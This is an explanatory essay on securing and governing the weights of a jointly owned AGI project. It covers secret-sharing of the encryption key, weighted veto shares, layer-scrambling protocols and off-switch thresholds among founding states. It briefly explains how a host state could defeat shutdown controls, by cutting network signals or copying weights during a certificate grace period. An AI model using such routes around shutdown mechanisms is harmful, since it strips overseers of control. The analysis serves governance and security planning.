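The cryptographer Adi Shamir invented an algebraic way to split a key among people who distrust one another. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

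Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number, 7. They work modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. They pick a random number, say 3, and use it as the slope of a line:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The first member gets f(1), which is 10. The second gets f(2), which is 13 and leaves a remainder of 2. The third gets f(3), which is 16 and leaves 5.

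Two points determine a line, so any two members can recover the secret. The first member has 10 and the second has 2. Between x = 1 and x = 2 the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Moving back from x = 1 to x = 0 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

One member alone learns nothing about the secret. The first member knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but each possible secret from 0 to 10 has one such line, and all are equally likely. To require six members instead of two, the project would replace the line with a curve that takes six points to determine. It would also use a prime number far larger than 11.

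The project could split the weights this way, but each share has to be as large as the secret. For a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights, nine shares would take up 18 terabytes. The founders could easily store that, but six of them would have to send a total of 12 terabytes to one place whenever they wanted to open the model. It is simpler to encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher and split only the 32-byte key. Every founder can then keep a full copy of the encrypted file, since the key is useless without it.

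The method also tolerates some losses and thefts. If any six of nine shares are enough, the members can lose three and still open the model. They can also issue new shares without changing the key by choosing a new random curve that hides the same secret. A spy who had stolen three old shares could not combine them with three new ones.

### Who could open the weights

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's proposal are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. With a two-thirds threshold, any six could open the weights and any four could prevent it.

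Six founders could therefore combine their shares of the key and open the weights without the United States, even though the plan's voting rules would let the United States block a release. A release needs the agreement of two-thirds of the founders and two-thirds of the votes, and the United States' 52% of the equity gives it 52% of the votes.

The draft treaty in the plan's appendix has a different problem. It includes only the vote-share test, so the United States could end up able to approve a release by itself. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15%, which together is just enough to pass a major decision. But companies and individuals may buy some of the remaining equity, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought all 23% on offer, and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which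 is enough to pass a major decision alone.

Giving the United States extra key shares would make its power over the key match its veto. Shamir describes a similar scheme for a company, in which the president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one. Suppose the United States gets four shares and the other eight founders get one each, and opening the weights takes nine of the 12. The other founders would be one share short without the United States. Opening the weights would therefore take the United States and at least five other founders.

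Key shares should not simply follow equity. The United States would hold 78% of the founders' equity, so with a two-thirds threshold it could unlock the weights alone.

Another option comes from arms control. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons considers treaty actions that need several countries' consent, where no country can stand in for another. Following his approach, the project could require two keys, give one to the United States and split the other so that any five of the remaining eight founders could supply it. Simmons notes that each country can also divide its own part, as the United States does when it requires two people to act together to launch a missile. The American key could be split between a president and a court so that neither could use it alone.

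A United States veto over the key could stop the other founders from using the model if an American government seized the project. They might want to open their encrypted copies and run the model on the half of the computing power that the plan places outside the United States. MacAskill's six-of-nine rule would let them do that, but with the weighted key the United States could block them by withholding its four shares. If it lost those shares, nobody could open the weights.

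### Running the model exposes the weights

A split key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, a machine assembles the signing key, signs a cheque and then destroys the key. A model's weights have to stay decrypted for as long as people are using it, because the chips need them for every word the model produces. During that time, the state hosting the data centre might copy the weights or refuse to encrypt them again. The contractor that trains the model could also copy the weights before anyone encrypts them.

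Whoever creates the key could also secretly keep a copy. A group can generate a key jointly so that no member sees all of it. But in practice the machine that encrypts the weights would need the whole key, so the members would have to inspect that machine.

A project could avoid exposing its full set of weights by never keeping them all in one place. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a model's layers among many participants. Each runs one piece of the model and passes the result to the next. An attacker might leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every piece, so neighbouring participants regularly scramble their weights. One multiplies some of its weights by a random matrix, and the next multiplies its own by the inverse. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers, but pieces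 copied at different times do not fit together.

Long and colleagues tested this on models with about half a billion and one billion weights. After 10,000 rounds of scrambling, the output was almost unchanged. Scrambling every 30 seconds added 3% to the models' response time. An attacker who tried to retrain mismatched pieces to work together needed at least 60% as much data as it takes to train a model from scratch.

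The method assumes that no attacker controls more than a small fraction of the computing power, but MacAskill's plan puts half of it in the United States. If the project divided the model into 20 pieces and ran ten copies of each on randomly chosen machines, a host with half the machines would have about a 98% chance of holding every piece.

The treaty could instead reserve some pieces for machines outside the host state. The host could no longer assemble the model from its own machines, but it would also depend on the other countries to keep theirs connected. Every word the model produced would have to pass between countries, which would slow it down. The tested models were also about a thousandth of the size of the trillion-weight model in the storage example, so this is still some way from a working arrangement for AGI.

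### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

No advance in code-breaking would defeat Shamir's method itself, because with too few shares, every possible key is equally likely, even to someone with unlimited computing power. But the cipher that encrypts the weights has no such guarantee, nor do the systems members might use to send shares over a network.

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. The US National Security Agency had already called for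 a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency also wanted operators of national security systems to make their algorithms easier to replace.

A joint project could use the post-quantum standards from the start and send the key shares by courier. If it sent them over a network, a spy could record six of them and read them once someone broke the encryption. Issuing new shares would not help, because the old six would still reveal the key. The project would have to encrypt the weights again under a new key, and anyone with the old key and a copy of the old encrypted file could still open it. Keeping encrypted copies in nine countries therefore carries some risk, even though nobody can read them today.

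Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before they told the public. In a joint project, a host state with that kind of advance knowledge might be able to read messages that its partners thought were secure.

### Who could switch the model off

An off switch could partly offset the split key's main weakness. Chips lose the contents of their working memory when the power goes off, so shutting down a data centre would leave only the encrypted file. The members would then have to agree before anyone could open it again. This would fail if the host had already saved an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

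MacAskill's plan does not specify whether one founder's leader could shut everything down alone. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal to put most of the computing power for frontier AI under an international body, would require about 30% of the member states to act together for a shutdown, which would be three out of nine founders.

The 30% figure is only an example, and the proposal allows for a threshold above 50%. The threshold is meant to let a minority stop a dangerous project, even if most members want to protect it, without letting one or two states abuse the switch. If the switches failed, states could fire missiles at the data centres, which the international body would deliberately build far from cities.

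Requiring three members to agree to a shutdown would greatly reduce the risk of a wrongful one. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 1% chance a year of trying to shut the model down by mistake or under threat. If any one of them can do it alone, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is almost 9% a year. If it takes three of them in the same year, the chance is less than 0.01%. This assumes the leaders act independently, but a foreign power that could threaten one of them might be able to threaten three.

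But requiring three members to use the off switch, rather than one, also makes it harder to stop a real seizure. Suppose the United States takes over the project, and each of the other eight founders has an independent 50% chance of being willing to use the switch. There is a 99.6% chance that at least one is willing, but only an 86% chance that at least three are. I would prefer the one-member threshold during a seizure and the three-member threshold in an ordinary year.

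A project could let any founder order a one-day pause of the model and require three founders to extend it. Even a short pause could do serious harm if hospitals and power grids depended on the model.

The researcher Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version to MacAskill. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's chips and could destroy its own if it thought others were breaking the agreement. The project would then lose only one member's chips to a false alarm. But the American chips would keep running even if all the other founders destroyed theirs. If the founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the United States would still have 78% of the project's original chips.

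Any switch also has to work after the host has taken over the building. If it relied on a shutdown signal, the host could cut the network connection before the signal arrived. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless another party keeps renewing a signed certificate. Cutting the connection would then eventually shut the model down. An ordinary network failure could do the same, so each certificate would have to last long enough for engineers to make repairs. The host could use that time to copy the weights.

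MacAskill doubts that the United States would let other leaders hold off switches ("Plausibly, the US wouldn't stand for this"). In the same footnote to Forethought's plan, he offers Finnveden's version as more palatable because it constrains the United States less. The other founders would have the most bargaining power before the project had its chips. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are among the founders because chip production depends on them, and MacAskill suggests that they could threaten to withhold supplies. That threat would be much weaker once the United States had the chips and a working AGI.
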